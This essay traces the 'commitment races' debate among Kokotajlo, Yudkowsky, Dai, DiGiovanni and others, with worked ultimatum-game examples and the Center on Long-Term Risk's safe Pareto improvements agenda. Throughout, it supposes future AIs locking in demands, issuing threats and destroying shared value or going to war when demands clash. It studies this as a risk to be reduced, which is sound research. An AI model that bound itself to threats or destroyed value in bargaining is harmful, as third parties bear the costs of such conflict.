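Yudkowsky later replied in the comments that commitment races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent that seems committed. He illustrated this with an ultimatum game over $10, in which he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it commits.

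The same rule covers other demands. For any demand of d dollars above 5, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability just below 5/d.

| Demand | Chance of agreement | Demander's average | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5.00 | About $3.33 |
| $8 | Just under 63% | Just under $5.00 | About $1.25 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5.00 | About $0.56 |

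In July 2009, Yudkowsky had suggested that AIs might deter unfair demands by refusing them outright. Refusing only some of the time loses less when the parties disagree only slightly. In the example with two standards of fairness, suppose B thinks A's fair share is 0.577 and A demands 0.618. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B would agree with a probability of just under 0.577/0.618, or about 93 per cent. The disagreement would then ruin about 7 per cent of their dealings, whereas Kokotajlo's AIs go to war. Yudkowsky also said he would not retaliate by looking for ways to harm what the other side values.

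He recalled inventing TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets $9. The 2009 record supports part of this account. In the August exchange, he said a central intuition behind his theory was that computing power, knowledge and self-control should not harm a rational agent. But his list of unsolved problems from the same summer included bargaining, so he had the suspicion long before he had a theory to justify it.

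Kokotajlo agreed with the reply, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning is not consequentialist in the narrow sense Kokotajlo had meant, because the player who refuses $4 out of $10 gives up money to avoid rewarding the demand. He was less sure that the first powerful AIs would reason this way. He argued that experts asked for an account of rationality would offer CDT, EDT or ordinary game theory, and that an AI might pick up one of these theories from its designers or surroundings and be caught in a race before it could improve on the theory.

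### Dai's doubts and DiGiovanni's objection

Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He wrote that he had thought about the problem "off and on since 2009" without much progress, and that others had got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game. Dai did not know how to generalise this into a decision theory, even one as informal as his original descriptions of UDT1.1 and UDT2.

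Dai thought the solution might instead be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, or for agents to mix racing with trade. He concluded that the problem is "a fundamental challenge to decision theory". Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have, not to claim to have derived one.

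Dai's recollection deserves more trust than most, because his comments from July 2009, August 2009 and November 2016 support it. The record doesn't show how steadily he worked on the problem between those dates, but he claimed only to have worked on it "off and on". We also can't conclude from his account that a solution is impossible, because only a few people had tried to find one.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considered Yudkowsky's reply inadequate for a different reason. Refusing unfair demands deters an opponent that adjusts its demands to that policy. But an opponent can instead reason that it will lose bargaining power if it compromises, and so commit itself never to settle for a fair share. It may also avoid revising its beliefs about other agents for the same reason. The agent that insists on fairness is then relying on others being consequentialists,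 just as a bully does.

In the $10 game, which policy does better depends on how many opponents have already locked in a demand. Suppose a fraction e have locked in a demand for $9, and the rest will demand whatever pays best against the agent's policy. An agent that always gives in gets $1 from every opponent. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule averages about 5(1 − e) + 0.56e dollars, which is better unless more than 90 per cent of opponents have locked in.

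Yudkowsky's rule may not deter a demander if some responders always give in. Suppose one in ten does and the rest follow the rule. A locked-in demand for $9 then averages about 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $5 = $5.40, which is better than asking for $5. To remove the incentive, the others would have to accept $9 only about 51 per cent of the time, not 56 per cent. They need to know how many responders always give in, and they may have to fix their policy before finding out. An agent that demands $9 in this population isn't acting like an idiot, even when the demand fails. DiGiovanni made a similar point when he told Kokotajlo that an agent may do something harmful and unprofitable because of a commitment that looked profitable when it was made.

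Another commenter argued that the other player could check which notion of fairness you use and punish you according to how far yours differs from its own. If your policy should shape the other player's incentives, its policy can try to shape yours for the same reason. Yudkowsky denied that intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, and said that he would refuse any offer below $9 from such an opponent. The commenter answered that this is bad for the opponent but also costs Yudkowsky the $1, and saw no reason why most superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) should settle on his idea of fairness. What they settle on may depend on their early beliefs.

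The disagreement is partly about how similarly agents reason. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argued that people who discuss these theories underestimate the value of technical work on AI conflict. He also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he found the usual arguments for expecting this overconfident. A later critic of the fair policy asked why someone who demands more than a fair share should infer that the other side is doing so too. Without a strong link between their decisions, a player who has not yet announced a policy may still expect to gain by being greedy.

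### Attempts to escape the race

Kokotajlo came to suspect that no simple rule in the same family as CDT, EDT and UDT would do well among many different agents that can learn about each other and bind themselves. He suggested adding a constraint to an ordinary decision rule so that the agent never takes an action it classifies as letting someone exploit it. He also suggested that an AI could keep thinking about most subjects but avoid thinking in detail about what its rivals might commit to until it had a sound policy for bargaining. Human history might help too, since some societies had to deal with people who could bind themselves by oaths.

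Kokotajlo remained worried but expected AIs to manage such conflicts better than people do. Dai replied that people are bad at this, and that an AI that learns from or defers to them might be no better. Kokotajlo agreed that an AI that defers to people would do about as well as they do, but thought that one that learns from them could in principle do better.

Other writers proposed changing how agents commit. Under one protocol, a commitment becomes binding only after a compulsory delay, and at the end of the delay each party can withdraw its commitment in light of what the others have decided. Its author conceded that this alone would start new races over the decision to withdraw. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested committing only to a procedure. When two agents meet, they would first agree on a description of their situation, then apply an accepted standard of fairness to it. They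 could then use what they had learned since committing, but the commenter acknowledged that they would still have to choose which standards to accept.

Dai's September 2023 post "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever" links to Kokotajlo's essay. In "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems", from February 2024, Soto challenged the idea that superintelligences will almost certainly avoid commitment races. He thought an updateless agent's starting beliefs would leave out too much about a world full of other reasoning agents. One reader proposed designing agents so that no information can harm them. Soto replied that this would require complete updatelessness, which he considered a bad idea.

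In April 2025, a forum contributor claimed to have a solution in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The contributor argued that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent can take as long as it likes to commit, provided it does so before simulating the others. Under this proposal, each side chooses its demand without seeing the other's and adds a rule that limits the loss if the demands overlap slightly.

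In the contributor's example, two agents divide a pie and each demands 51 per cent. Each first destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent. It then destroys a further 0.5 per cent of the pie, from the other's share, for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with a share s, where s = 49 − 0.5(51 − s), so each gets 47 per cent. The second penalty discourages an agent from demanding 70 per cent on the chance that the other will ask for only 30.

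The method works only if the two demands add up to little more than 100 per cent. If each side demands 50 + d per cent and applies the same rule, each ends up with 50 − 3d. Two demands of 60 per cent leave each side with 20, and two demands of about 67 per cent leave nothing. The contributor expected superintelligences to guess each other's demands well, which is close to assuming that they already agree about what is fair.

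Within a day, the contributor had become less certain and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately. On 16 April the contributor described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do well to make an exception for opponents that bound themselves without knowing about the exception. Yielding to them would not encourage anyone to become like them, since their decision did not depend on it. But then an agent that binds itself in ignorance wins, and the race may start again. A reader had argued that refusing to yield to such an opponent still punishes the earlier decision to become one. The contributor now thought this might be the better explanation of how races end fairly, but was less sure that they do end fairly.

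DiGiovanni has concentrated on making clashes less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. According to the center, such changes can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power, and the parties need not agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AIs could keep their different standards but agree in advance to accept some result less destructive than war if their demands clash.

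But agents may change their demands once a clash is less harmful. In the earlier $10 split, in which two AIs could each lock in a demand for $9, each did so 80 per cent of the time and averaged $1.80. If an agreement gave each AI $0.50 instead of nothing when they clashed, and they still locked in 80 per cent of the time, their average would rise to $2.12. But locking in would be less risky, so in the new equilibrium they would do it 89 per cent of the time and average only $1.44. An improvement of this kind is safe only if it doesn't encourage the parties to demand more.

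The agenda covers AIs that can commit credibly, for instance by deploying subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can inspect. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this ability to allow new kinds of cooperation, but also to let several parties lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements or weaken other parties' incentives to accept them. The plan begins with developing evaluations and datasets. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni had favoured leaving most questions about bargaining strategy to more capable AIs, provided that people put such safeguards in place before it is too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists the subject as one of its two main agendas, with plans for 2027.
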